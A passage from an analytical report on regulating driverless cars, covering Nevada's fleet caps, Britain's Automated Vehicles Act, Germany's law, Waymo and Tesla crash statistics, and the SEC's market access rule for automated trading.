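Nevada went further than Texas by limiting how many cars a company may run. On August 20, 2026, the Nevada Transportation Authority approved applications from Tesla, Waymo and Aviari to carry paying passengers in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas. For the first 12 months, Tesla may operate up to 5,000 cars, and Waymo and Aviari up to 1,000 each, according to the Nevada Department of Business & Industry's *Nevada Transportation Authority Approves Autonomous Vehicle Network Applications* (2026).

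The companies also need the authority's approval before they change their operational design domain, the area they serve or their operating parameters. They must provide vehicle inspection documents, report crashes, submit their fares and give first responders a 24-hour contact. The authority issues each permit only after its staff have verified that the company has met the conditions, which, as in California, do not include a driving test.

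A cap on fleet size limits how often a shared fault can recur before someone fixes it, though it does not make any individual car safer. Waymo took eight weeks from the first known school-bus violation to finish updating its cars. If a similar fault caused one violation a week for every 100 cars, there would be 80 violations in eight weeks with a fleet of 1,000 and 400 with a fleet of 5,000. In Texas, the number of violations would depend on how many cars the company had chosen to add to its list.

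The size of the cap therefore matters, and Nevada's figures are hard to explain on safety grounds. Tesla's limit was five times as high as Waymo's, although Waymo had far more experience carrying passengers without a driver. The authority did not give its reasons in the announcement. The caps may reflect how many cars each company planned to run. If so, they would restrain unexpected expansion but would not hold back a company whose cars have a short safety record.

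## Britain and Germany: approving the driving system before use

Britain and Germany both require a public authority to approve the driving system before a car enters regular service with nobody driving it. California's staged permits are similar, but officials there review documents and do not test how a car drives. Germany's law dates from July 2021. Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* goes further towards a driving test for software, though by December 2026 the government had not authorised any vehicle under it.

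### The British test

A vehicle passes the Act's self-driving test if its maker intends it to travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it to step in immediately. A car that needs constant monitoring, as Uber said its Volvos did in 2016, therefore cannot pass. "Safely" means to an acceptably safe standard, and "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction.

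Officials judge the car for particular places and conditions, so it could pass for motorways in daylight and fail for central London. The authorisation must list those places and conditions, known as the operational design domain, which makes them legally binding, as in a California deployment permit. The vehicle also needs type approval, an official check against technical standards, whereas American manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet such standards.

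### Who answers for the car

Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally a company, which is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to meet the test's standard. The entity must be of good repute, competent and financially sound. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025) describes financial soundness as having enough money, or insurance, to update the software throughout the vehicle's life, respond to the regulator and pay penalties. This requirement directly addresses Shavell's judgment-proof problem, as well as a risk he did not have to consider, that a bankrupt company leaves its cars on the road with nobody to fix their software.

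If no one in the car can take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems. The same company can be both the operator and the self-driving entity. If they are separate companies, the government can penalise the self-driving entity for a traffic infraction unless the operator's breach of its licensing rules was the only cause. After a mistake like the remote assistant's over the Austin school bus, British investigators would have to ask whether the operator had broken a rule, perhaps on staff training.

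Some cars will drive themselves for only part of a journey, with a person in the driving seat. The Act calls this person the user-in-charge and gives them immunity from offences that arise from how the car drives. The immunity has exceptions:

- The car has asked the person to take over and the time allowed has run out.
- The person has left the car parked illegally.
- The car has entered a road without paying a required toll.
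- The person has tampered with the equipment to use the system outside its authorised conditions.

The user-in-charge must still be sober, awake and licensed. The immunity also depends on the authorisation, so it would not have protected the safety driver in Tempe, who was supervising an experimental car.

The sanctions are much heavier than a traffic ticket. An infraction is anything the car does that would be an offence if a person were in control. A single infraction gives the government grounds to restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and the government can also suspend it on suspicion while it investigates. A compliance notice can order the company to take steps to prevent a repeat, which in Austin could have meant keeping Waymo's cars away from schools at the start and end of the day. Regulations may tie the maximum fine to the company's turnover.

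Giving the government false safety information carries up to five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if the truth would have revealed a higher risk of a certain kind of crash, and a crash of that kind then kills or seriously injures someone. Regulations can require the company to nominate an individual responsible for its information. If the company commits the basic offence, that person does too, unless they took all reasonable precautions. Cruise, by comparison, paid a $500,000 criminal fine for its false report.

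### "Careful and competent" as an entry test

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to write safety principles that aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers". The phrase comes from a conduct rule in the Road Traffic Act 1988, which defines careless driving as driving that falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. A court applies that rule to one piece of driving after it has happened, with evidence from witnesses and perhaps video. Applying the same standard under the 2024 Act means predicting how the software will perform over every mile it drives.

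A careful and competent driver is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The draft principles in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed that automated vehicles should match this standard, although the Act would allow a higher one. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence thought matching it was too low a bar for machines that never get tired. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that going beyond the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving would delay both the cars and their safety benefits.

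The draft has ten principles, including obeying traffic law and the Highway Code, anticipating hazards, behaving predictably and responding to the emergency services. It sets no numerical standard, such as a percentage reduction in crashes. The department's main reason is that British fleets will be too small for some years to produce statistically significant results. Crash data also arrive only after the decision to authorise.

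Nobody knows how often careful and competent drivers crash, because crash statistics mix them with everyone else. The draft requires any comparison with people to use data representative of British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, so a company could not simply rely on its record in Phoenix. That data would be hard to collect.

Officials will therefore look mainly at behaviour. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt the framework that human examiners use. The department reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the whole fleet will be as safe as such a driver. This reasoning is roughly right for people but is an assumption when applied to software. Besides a road test, the department expects evidence from simulation and test tracks, and the draft UN regulation requires a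 safety case and a review of how the company manages safety.

### Where Britain stands in late 2026

The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both Houses of Parliament approve the safety principles. The consultation on the draft closed on September 9, 2026, and the government plans to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027.

Companies can already apply to run driverless pilots under a separate part of the Act, which came into force on May 15, 2026. A taxi-like pilot needs a vehicle special order from the transport department, which can revoke it, and a passenger permit. According to Jones Day's *Driverless vehicles on British roads* (2026), the passenger permit replaces transport rules that a car without a driver cannot meet. Permits can last up to five years, but the first will run for about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's summary of the 2026 regulations.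 Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher at the University of Warwick, welcomed the short permits because operators will be reassessed periodically instead of getting an indefinite licence.

Nobody in London had finished the first stage of the permit process by early September, according to The Next Web's *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (2026). Uber and the British company Wayve started a paid service there on September 3 with 15 cars, but under ordinary private hire licences, which require a driver who stays legally responsible throughout. EconoTimes (2026) reported that the rides still had licensed drivers on November 1.

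Passenger permits in London also need the consent of Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, whereas Arizona and Texas bar cities from regulating driverless cars at all. In October 2026 the London Assembly Transport Committee called for TfL to take over the permit power in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* The committee also doubted that safety results from American cities would carry over to London's streets. The government wants to keep the decision national so that safety standards do not vary between cities. Connick (2026) wrote in *Automated passenger services permitting in London* that there were no plans to change the roles.

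Britain's rules on testing are far looser. A company can test on public roads without a special permit if it obeys ordinary traffic law and has a competent, licensed person ready to take control. A non-binding government code of practice recommends a safety case and proper training. Uber's programme in Tempe could have started in Britain on much the same terms, although a court could have held any departure from the code against the company.

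### Germany's version

Germany amended its Road Traffic Act in 2021 to allow cars without a driver in regular service, and a 2022 ordinance added detailed procedures. The Federal Motor Transport Authority must first grant an operating permit for the vehicle. An authority in the relevant state must then approve the area where it will run, and the vehicle must be registered. One early approval, in November 2022, covered Mercedes cars that park themselves in a single garage at Stuttgart airport.

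| | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves the driving system | Vehicle Certification Agency, for the transport secretary | Federal Motor Transport Authority |
| Who decides where it may drive | The same authorisation lists places and conditions; local authorities must also consent to taxi-like services | A state authority approves each operating area |
| Human oversight of an empty car | A licensed operator handles problems | A technical supervisor can switch off the car and approve manoeuvres |
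| Who compensates victims first | The vehicle's insurer, which can then pursue the company at fault | The vehicle's keeper and its insurer |
| Status in late 2026 | Pilots only | In force since July 2021 |

The most distinctive part of the German law is its requirement for a technical supervisor, a person with technical training who can work remotely, does not steer, and need not watch the car constantly. If a broken-down van blocks the lane and the car could pass it only by crossing a solid line, the car must reach a minimal risk condition and can propose a manoeuvre, which the supervisor approves or refuses. Waymo's remote assistants do something similar. The mistake in Austin suggests that the supervisor's training matters as much as the requirement to have one.

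Germany's law was not enough to bring driverless taxis to the country. The London committee found that no European city had a fully driverless passenger service by October 2026, more than five years after the German law passed. Waymo opened one to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Approval rules may explain some of that gap, but Waymo is an American company that started in its home market, and German developers were also less advanced.

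### What a driving test for software can measure

The best recent example of such a test comes from Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility for automated vehicles. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tried the test on Autoware, an open-source driving system that many researchers use. They treated the software as a black box, so a regulator could run the test without a company's code.

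The first part resembles a licence test, with 14 competencies such as following a car, turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian. For the competency in which a car cuts in, the researchers took 11,701 real examples and described each by the gap between the cars and the difference in their speeds. They then calculated how hard the test car would have to brake and compared this with how hard people brake. They left out cases that no human could survive and deliberately included many of the harder ones. Autoware ran each case three times and failed the competency if it collided in any run.

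Autoware passed 6 of the 14 tests. It obeyed traffic lights and hit nobody at crosswalks, but it hit the pedestrian in 79% of runs where one crossed away from a crosswalk. Uber's car killed Elaine Herzberg in the same situation. The pass mark is strict enough that Autoware failed the test on left turns across traffic even though it collided in only about 3% of runs.

The second part measures a crash rate on a simulated route with six signalled junctions and three roundabouts. The simulated drivers imitate real ones closely enough that they crash about as often as drivers in Michigan, roughly three times per million miles. Waiting for them to do something dangerous would take too long, so the simulator makes dangerous behaviour more common and then corrects for it. If a driver runs a red light in front of the car once every 100,000 miles in reality but once every 100 miles in the simulator,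 each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

After about 3,500 laps, Autoware's estimated crash rate was 3.01 per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout after another car edged in.

Autoware was easy to catch, because an ordinary drive of 1,000 miles would probably have exposed it too. Systems that fail rarely are harder for a regulator to catch. Autoware hit nobody in 150 crosswalk runs, but a system that hit the pedestrian in one run out of every hundred would still have about a one in five chance of hitting nobody in 150 runs. The crash-rate test is meant to find rarer faults, and its correction makes the estimate right on average. But if a system's crashes come from events that the simulator hardly ever produces, a test of any practical length will usually miss them and underestimate the crash rate.

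Waymo's known failures involved school buses, closed freeway lanes and floodwater. It could probably drive this route very well even with all of those faults. The 14 competencies cover the types of collision behind 63% of crashes in the local county. That is a sensible place to start, but it leaves out a lot.

The researchers also bypassed Autoware's perception, giving it the exact position of every object. A system with the classification fault in Uber's software might therefore have passed. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest adding simulated sensors. They also tested a Tesla on a real track, where it had to use its own cameras. It passed all ten cases, but that is far too few to establish much about its safety.

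### When the software changes

A certificate applies to the version that officials tested. Autoware's developers fixed the roundabout fault after the researchers reported it, so the published score is already for an older version. Updates can also make a whole fleet worse at once, as Waymo's August 2025 release did.

Arizona's failed SB 1417 would have required approval for every update, which would have delayed safety fixes, while California's rules exempt updates altogether. In December 2025 the British department asked when a software change should need reauthorisation, and in June 2026 it was still planning to consult on the details of authorisation.

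A compromise would be to rerun the simulations on every release and require full reapproval only for large changes. The Mcity laps took about 936 hours, but they are independent, so more computers could cut that to a day or two. Regulators could also add a scenario after each serious incident. For example, a school-bus scenario added after the incidents in Atlanta and Austin would protect other cities. Companies would eventually train their systems on a fixed set of cases, so regulators would need to keep some cases secret or vary them, as the simulator already does.

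Under the British Act, an authorised car must also continue to meet the test. The government must look into incidents and publish a yearly report on how the cars perform. Independent inspectors will investigate crashes without assigning blame, as they do for aircraft. These checks rely on regulators noticing problems, and in Austin the school district's cameras found most of the violations. The Act allows ministers to require police and councils to report incidents, which would help.

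### The cost of waiting

The harm from delaying cars that are safer than human drivers depends on how many cars are delayed. About five people die for every billion miles driven in Britain. A thousand robotaxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would cover 50 million miles. Even if they never crashed, delaying them by a year would lead to about 0.25 more deaths, plus a larger number of injuries. The harm is greater if the late start also postpones widespread use, because the country then loses a year of benefits at full scale.

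The British government has responded by keeping the safety standard at equivalence and allowing driverless pilots before the full system is ready. Neither measure has yet put a driverless taxi on the road. Safety testing is only part of the reason. *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year* (Kersley, 2026) attributed the delay to infighting at TfL and a power struggle at City Hall as well as technical problems. By October, TfL had promised guidance on how it would decide whether to consent to a service but had not said when it would publish it.

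## What the crash records show about the two regimes

Waymo has driven more than 80 million miles without a human driver in each of the Phoenix area, where it needs no approval, and the San Francisco Bay Area, where it needs permits. In both, its cars crash much less often than human drivers do. The records don't show which state's rules work better, partly because the answer depends on how researchers estimate the human crash rate, and partly because few companies except Waymo publish their mileage.

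### Waymo's figures and the human benchmark

Through June 2026 Waymo's cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat, in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes on those miles with a human benchmark, an estimate of how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It publishes the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided, which together imply these counts:

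| Type of crash | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

The 95% figure depends on about three crashes, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. The figure could also be slightly too high, because Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms the injury, and marks the case as unknown if it can't get the report in time.

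To build the benchmark, Waymo starts with police crash records and official traffic estimates for the counties where it operates, and keeps only passenger vehicles on surface streets. It then counts vehicles in crashes rather than crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company's mileage covers only its own side of a collision, so the per-vehicle rate is the fair comparison. Nationally, counting vehicles instead of crashes raises the human rate from 1.9 to 3.3 per million miles.

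Waymo then makes two corrections, for location and for crashes that never reach the police. Suppose people have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. If Waymo does 70% of its driving downtown, the fair benchmark is 4.8, the rate people would have if they drove where Waymo drives. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo also raises the human injury rate by about 47%. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the serious-injury and airbag benchmarks for unreported crashes, so those comparisons probably understate its advantage.

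The comparison excludes freeways, so the 82% figure that Waymo cited after California restricted its freeway driving doesn't apply to them. The benchmark also represents the average driver rather than Britain's "careful and competent" driver. Waymo has compared its collision avoidance with a model of a sober driver who is watching the hazard, but it can't calculate a crash rate from that without knowing how many miles such drivers cover.

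### An independent count

Waymo has a stake in these results, although other researchers can reproduce them from public data. The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by American insurers. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used the reports that companies filed under the Standing General Order from July 2021 to December 2024. It found the 76% reduction in Phoenix that Kidd discussed with KJZZ.

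The crash records were hard to compare because companies had to report any contact, while a human driver who scrapes a bumper often tells nobody. The researchers read the written account of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring the car's expensive sensors and the company name on its doors. Two of the three had to agree, and they settled the remaining cases by discussion. They counted "maybe" as yes, which makes the driverless cars look worse.

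Only 159 of the 736 crashes passed this test, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with no human driver. Over about 50 million miles, that is a rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%) than the 4.06 for human drivers on non-freeway roads in the same urban areas. For injury crashes the reduction is 81%, close to Waymo's own figure, even though the two methods handle unreported crashes differently.

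Part of the injury reduction comes from empty cars rather than better driving. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo had nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in the share that injure someone. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. That is a good reply about the total reduction, but it doesn't show how much safer a passenger is in a Waymo than in an ordinary car.

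The accounts also suggest that other drivers cause most of the serious crashes. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind in 48 of them and from another direction in 24. Responsibility was mixed or unclear in four. In one, a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica during drop-off time, after braking from 17 mph to 6. It was under the 25 mph limit, but a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away. A careful driver might have been going more slowly, and a crash rate is not enough to judge whether the car should have been.

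### Comparing crash types without mileage

Jang studied what kind of crash is likely once one has happened. This narrower question can be answered without mileage data, so the analysis could include every company that files reports. Jang used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the companies' written accounts into the crash types that federal statisticians use, then compared the mix with a national sample of police-reported crashes from 2021 to 2024.

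Two differences appeared under every definition of a reportable crash that Jang used. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, such as a left turn in front of oncoming traffic, made up less than half as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. Single-vehicle crashes also made up a smaller share of driverless crashes, between 19% and 56% of their share among human crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle in front about once for every eight times that another vehicle hit it, whereas for human drivers the ratio is one to one.

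This fits Waymo's figures, which show 15 injury crashes at intersections where 404 were expected, while rear-end crashes were down only by about half. But the mix of crash types doesn't measure how often a fleet crashes. A fleet with three times as many crashes of every kind as human drivers would have the same mix. For the same reason, the method couldn't detect the effect of a permit system that reduced all kinds of crash equally.

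### Phoenix against San Francisco

The simplest test of the two regimes is to compare Waymo's crash records in Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo and Teoh et al. both publish figures for each city, but the two sets of figures lead to opposite conclusions.

| Measure, per million miles | City | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 (Institute) | Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% |
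| | San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% |
| Injury crashes, through June 2026 (Waymo) | Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| | San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

Waymo's own crash rate is a little lower in Phoenix than in San Francisco on both measures, but the two sources disagree about human drivers. The Institute estimates that people in Phoenix crash almost twice as often as people in San Francisco, while Waymo estimates that they crash less than a third as often. Because the ranking depends on this comparison with human drivers, someone could use the Institute's figures to argue that Arizona's light regulation gets better results, or Waymo's to credit California's permits.

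Several choices produce that reversal. The Institute's "San Francisco" is the whole urban area, including Oakland, whereas Waymo concentrates on the dense streets where its cars spend most of their time. Arizona's threshold for reporting a crash to the police is $300 of damage, against $1,000 in California, so the Phoenix records include more minor human crashes. The official traffic estimates also fell sharply in Phoenix and rose sharply in San Francisco in 2024, which Teoh and colleagues thought might be an error. With the 2023 human rate, San Francisco's reduction would be 43% instead of 35%.

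The Institute's figures for injury crashes differ much less between the two cities, with reductions of about 81% in Phoenix and 76% in San Francisco, but they are based on seven Waymo crashes in one city and five in the other. Even for all police-reportable crashes, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one observed between Waymo's two rates about one time in five.

Better data on human drivers would make the cities easier to compare, but the comparison still wouldn't measure the effect of regulation. Waymo sends its software fixes to the whole fleet, and it chose to apply California's freeway restriction in Phoenix too. If California's permits make Waymo more careful, Phoenix gets much of the benefit, so the two cities could have identical records even if the permits mattered a great deal. Phoenix also has wide, straight roads, while San Francisco has hills, fog and more pedestrians,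 so a difference in their crash records could come from driving conditions rather than regulation.

Companies also choose where to operate. Uber took its cars to Arizona to avoid a permit, and a company with weak software has more reason than Waymo to do the same. A state with light rules could therefore attract companies with weaker software and have a worse crash record, even if its rules had no effect on how any given company behaves.

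There is also too little mileage to compare the two regimes reliably. If permits cut Waymo's injury crashes by a fifth, which would be a large effect for a regulation, researchers would need about 530 million miles under each regime to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Waymo has driven 92 million miles in Phoenix and 82 million in the Bay Area.

Texas offers a slightly better test because its rules changed on May 28, 2026. Researchers could compare each company's crash rate before and after that date, with Arizona as the control. But the new authorization requires little more than self-certification, so any effect is likely to be small.

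### Tesla's record in Texas

Comparisons between Waymo's cities also miss what may be the largest effect of a permit system, which is to keep some companies' cars off the road. Tesla runs cars with no human on board in Texas but can't offer paid driverless rides in California. California's permits have prevented some injuries if Tesla's cars are more dangerous than human drivers, but have lost the state a safety benefit if they are safer.

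By early 2026 Tesla had reported 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles of robotaxi service in Austin, about one every 57,000 miles, with a safety monitor in the front seat. It began removing the monitors on January 22. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, reports 43 Tesla robotaxi crashes in the federal data by the end of September, 19 with monitors and 24 without. The driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles, so they had about 12 crashes per million miles.

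That looks far worse than the human rate in Austin, which the Institute puts at 3.48 per million miles, but the human figure counts only crashes reported to the police. The Institute judged that 22% of the industry's reported crashes were serious enough to be reported to the police. If the same were true of Tesla's, its rate would be about 2.6, slightly better than a human driver's. The true share is probably higher, because since June 2025 companies no longer have to report the most trivial contacts. So the public data can't show whether Tesla's cars are somewhat safer than human drivers or more than three times as likely to crash.

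The comparison with Waymo is more informative. Under the older rule, which required reports of even the slightest touch, Waymo's driverless cars had about 7.4 crashes per million miles after the Institute excluded incidents that weren't really crashes on public roads. These exclusions cut the industry's total by about a quarter. The same reduction would leave Tesla with 9 crashes per million miles, still more than Waymo, even though Tesla reported under a looser threshold. This comparison is only suggestive, because Tesla is newer to driverless operation and had only 24 crashes.

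Tesla's robotaxis appear to be crashing less often per mile, although Motorhead argues that they are getting worse because driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) reported the 380,000-mile total in late July. If that total counts the same miles as Motorhead's, Tesla had about nine crashes in its first 380,000 or so driverless miles and 15 in the next 1.6 million, so its crash rate fell by more than half. In that case, Tesla was also claiming no "notable" incidents when it had several crashes to report, and it would be useful to know what it considers notable.

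Motorhead also found five crashes in which a remote employee was driving the Tesla, three of them since the monitors began to leave. In four, the car had stopped or couldn't proceed before the employee took over. None of the more than 2,700 reports by Waymo and Zoox since 2021 describes a remote employee driving at the moment of a crash. Tesla's reports have also been hard to check, because Tesla was redacting its written crash accounts when Understanding AI did its review. At least some of these accounts are now public, since Motorhead quotes from them.

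The newest evidence is on Tesla's Cybercab, which crashed eight times in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). There is no published mileage for those cars, so eight could be a good record or a bad one.

### How many miles would settle the death rate?

Supporters of driverless cars usually talk about saving lives, but deaths are the hardest outcome to measure because they are so rare. The US traffic death rate was 1.10 per 100 million miles in 2025, according to NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026), and 0.99 in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026). The National Safety Council, a non-profit that makes its own estimates, put the rate for the first half of 2026 at 1.12 in *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026).

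A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers, at the 2025 rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, would have an average of *x* = *m* × 1.10 / 100 million deaths over *m* miles. The chance that it has none is *e*^(−*x*), which falls to 5% when *x* reaches about 3.0. So a fleet with no deaths must drive 3.0 / 1.10 × 100 million, or about 272 million miles, to show with 95% confidence that it is safer than human drivers. Waymo reached 271.3 million miles in June 2026.

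Waymo's cars have been in at least two fatal crashes. In January 2025, according to Humanoid Liability's *waymo 2025 incident tracker*, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo in Tempe that was slowing to turn into a parking lot, and another car then hit the rider. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of the federal filing, describes the Waymo as yielding to a pedestrian with its turn signal on.

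Neither death looks like the Waymo's fault, but both belong in the count because the human rate also includes deaths that a careful driver could not have prevented. The test is how likely a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would be to have two or fewer deaths. If *x* is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, that probability is *e*^(−*x*) × (1 + *x* + *x*²/2). It falls to 5% when *x* is about 6.3, which requires 572 million miles.

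The national rate is not a good match, however. It includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts people killed, while Waymo's total counts its cars in fatal crashes. The Institute's data allow a closer comparison. Human drivers in its cities had 4,895 involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice the national death rate, and it halves the mileage that Waymo needs:

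| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed, national death rate | Miles needed, city fatal-crash rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 431 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 572 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 705 million | 352 million |

By the closer benchmark, Waymo was about 15 million miles short in June, less than a month's driving at its pace in the first half of 2026. It has probably passed the mark since, unless there has been a third fatal crash. OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), a machine-written summary, mentions an undated fatal collision that could be either of the two known crashes or a third. Road deaths have also fallen since the Institute's study period, so a current city rate would be somewhat lower than 2.2 and the mileage needed somewhat higher.

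If Waymo's fatal crashes continue at one every 136 million miles, it will need about 2.4 billion miles, nine times its total in June, to show that it beats the national rate of 1.10. Waymo doesn't claim a lower death rate yet, and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistical test. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), published in Bloomberg CityLab in January, makes the sceptic's case and adds that there are better ways to prevent fatal crashes even if the technology does prove less dangerous. The scepticism is still reasonable for deaths but much harder to sustain for injuries, since human drivers would have had more than a thousand injury crashes where Waymo had fewer than 200.

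No regulator could make a new company prove a lower death rate before letting it operate, because the company would need a large fleet on the road to collect the evidence. Injury crashes are a more practical test. A company with one injury crash could show that it beats human drivers after about 1.3 million miles on Waymo's benchmark, or 3.2 million on the Institute's lower one. Both are far more than the 100,000 test miles that California requires of cars. An average human driver would have a 69% to 86% chance of driving 100,000 miles without an injury crash, so a clean record at that stage is weak evidence that a company's cars are safer than human drivers.

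### What crash counts leave out

Some of the most serious failures of driverless cars never appear in crash rates because they involved no collision. A Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin in March 2026, according to The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* (2026), and such delays rarely appear in the federal data. Neither the freeway work-zone entries in California nor the illegal school-bus passes in Austin caused collisions. All of these incidents endanger people who depend on drivers following the rules, such as a road crew or a child crossing in front of a bus, but hundreds of violations may occur before anyone is harmed.

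Some harm occurs without a collision. The OECD summary mentions test drivers hurt when their cars braked suddenly. In early March 2026 a Waymo in Miami reached the edge of its permitted area and stopped across a highway on-ramp for 45 minutes while other cars swerved around it. The Understanding AI review concluded that Waymo's biggest mistakes came from stopping in the wrong place.

One of those stops caused a crash that Waymo's comparison excludes. In October 2025 a routing error sent a Waymo that wasn't qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane just beyond an entrance ramp, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got past, but a fifth hit a pickup truck while trying to go around the Waymo. The truck broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

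Waymo reported the crash to NHTSA, as the Standing General Order requires when its car may have contributed. But its benchmark comparison leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo, because the police records used for human drivers don't list untouched vehicles. Although this exclusion is statistically fair and probably makes little difference over many miles, it means the comparison misses the kind of mistake Waymo seems most prone to.

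The crash data also omit how long an incident lasted. In November 2025 a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, and the car ran over his foot at 4 mph. The data list this as one minor collision, although the car stayed on his foot for more than eight minutes, until emergency workers lifted it off.

Regulators would need different measures for these failures, such as the share of stopped school buses a fleet passes illegally or the number of minutes it blocks emergency vehicles per million miles. Most of these measures have no human benchmark because nobody records how often people do the same. Regulators could still compare companies with each other or track one company over time, and traffic codes can forbid passing a stopped school bus without a benchmark.

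### The Institute's complaint about federal monitoring

The Institute's president, David Harkey, said in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data system "isn't good enough to allow continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion". NHTSA designed the Standing General Order mainly to find defects and support recalls, and Teoh and colleagues had to do a lot of work by hand before they could calculate a rate from it. They identified several problems:

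- Companies must report crashes but not miles.
- The files contained 1,692 reports of 977 separate incidents, with no field marking the best report of each.
- Nearly all the written accounts had redactions, and companies had blacked out some completely.
- The injury categories don't match those that police use for human crashes.
- The files show whether the system was on in the 30 seconds before a crash but not who or what was driving at impact, and they don't separate remote driving from remote advice.

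The 2025 amendment to the order also fixed another problem by raising the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers. The researchers want NHTSA to go further and require mileage by month, place and type of operation, in a form anyone can download and get answers from immediately. They warned that reading every account by hand won't be sustainable as fleets grow.

Jang's study tested whether a language model could do the reading instead. Among 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car did the hitting, the model recognised only seven. The companies write the accounts, and the model tended to adopt their version of events even though it was told to rely on the physical contact alone. Better software won't fix this problem, because a human reader with only the same text could make the same mistake.

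California's 2026 rules already require part of what the Institute wants from Washington, since every permit holder must report its mileage each quarter. Arizona and Texas, which have lighter rules, don't require this. Even after several more years of driving, researchers may be able to calculate a crash rate for every company with a California permit, but in Arizona and Texas only for companies that choose to publish their mileage, which those with bad records have little reason to do.

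## Automated trading: licensed firms, unlicensed programs

Securities regulators license the firm that trades and some of its staff, but not the trading program. In the United States, a brokerage firm must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and its traders must pass exams. The program needs no approval and nobody certifies its capability, but the firm must put automatic checks between it and the exchange.

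### The market access rule

Exchanges accept orders only from their members, so almost everyone else must trade through a broker. The SEC relied on this arrangement when it adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), the rule also covers brokers that let customers trade directly on an exchange through the broker's connection.

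The broker's system must refuse any order that would take a customer, or the firm itself, past a preset credit or capital limit. For example, if a customer has a $1 million limit and $900,000 of orders outstanding, the system must block another order for $200,000. It must also block duplicate orders and orders outside set price or size ranges. The system must apply these checks before an order reaches the market, and they are the same whether a person, a simple script or an AI model produced the order.

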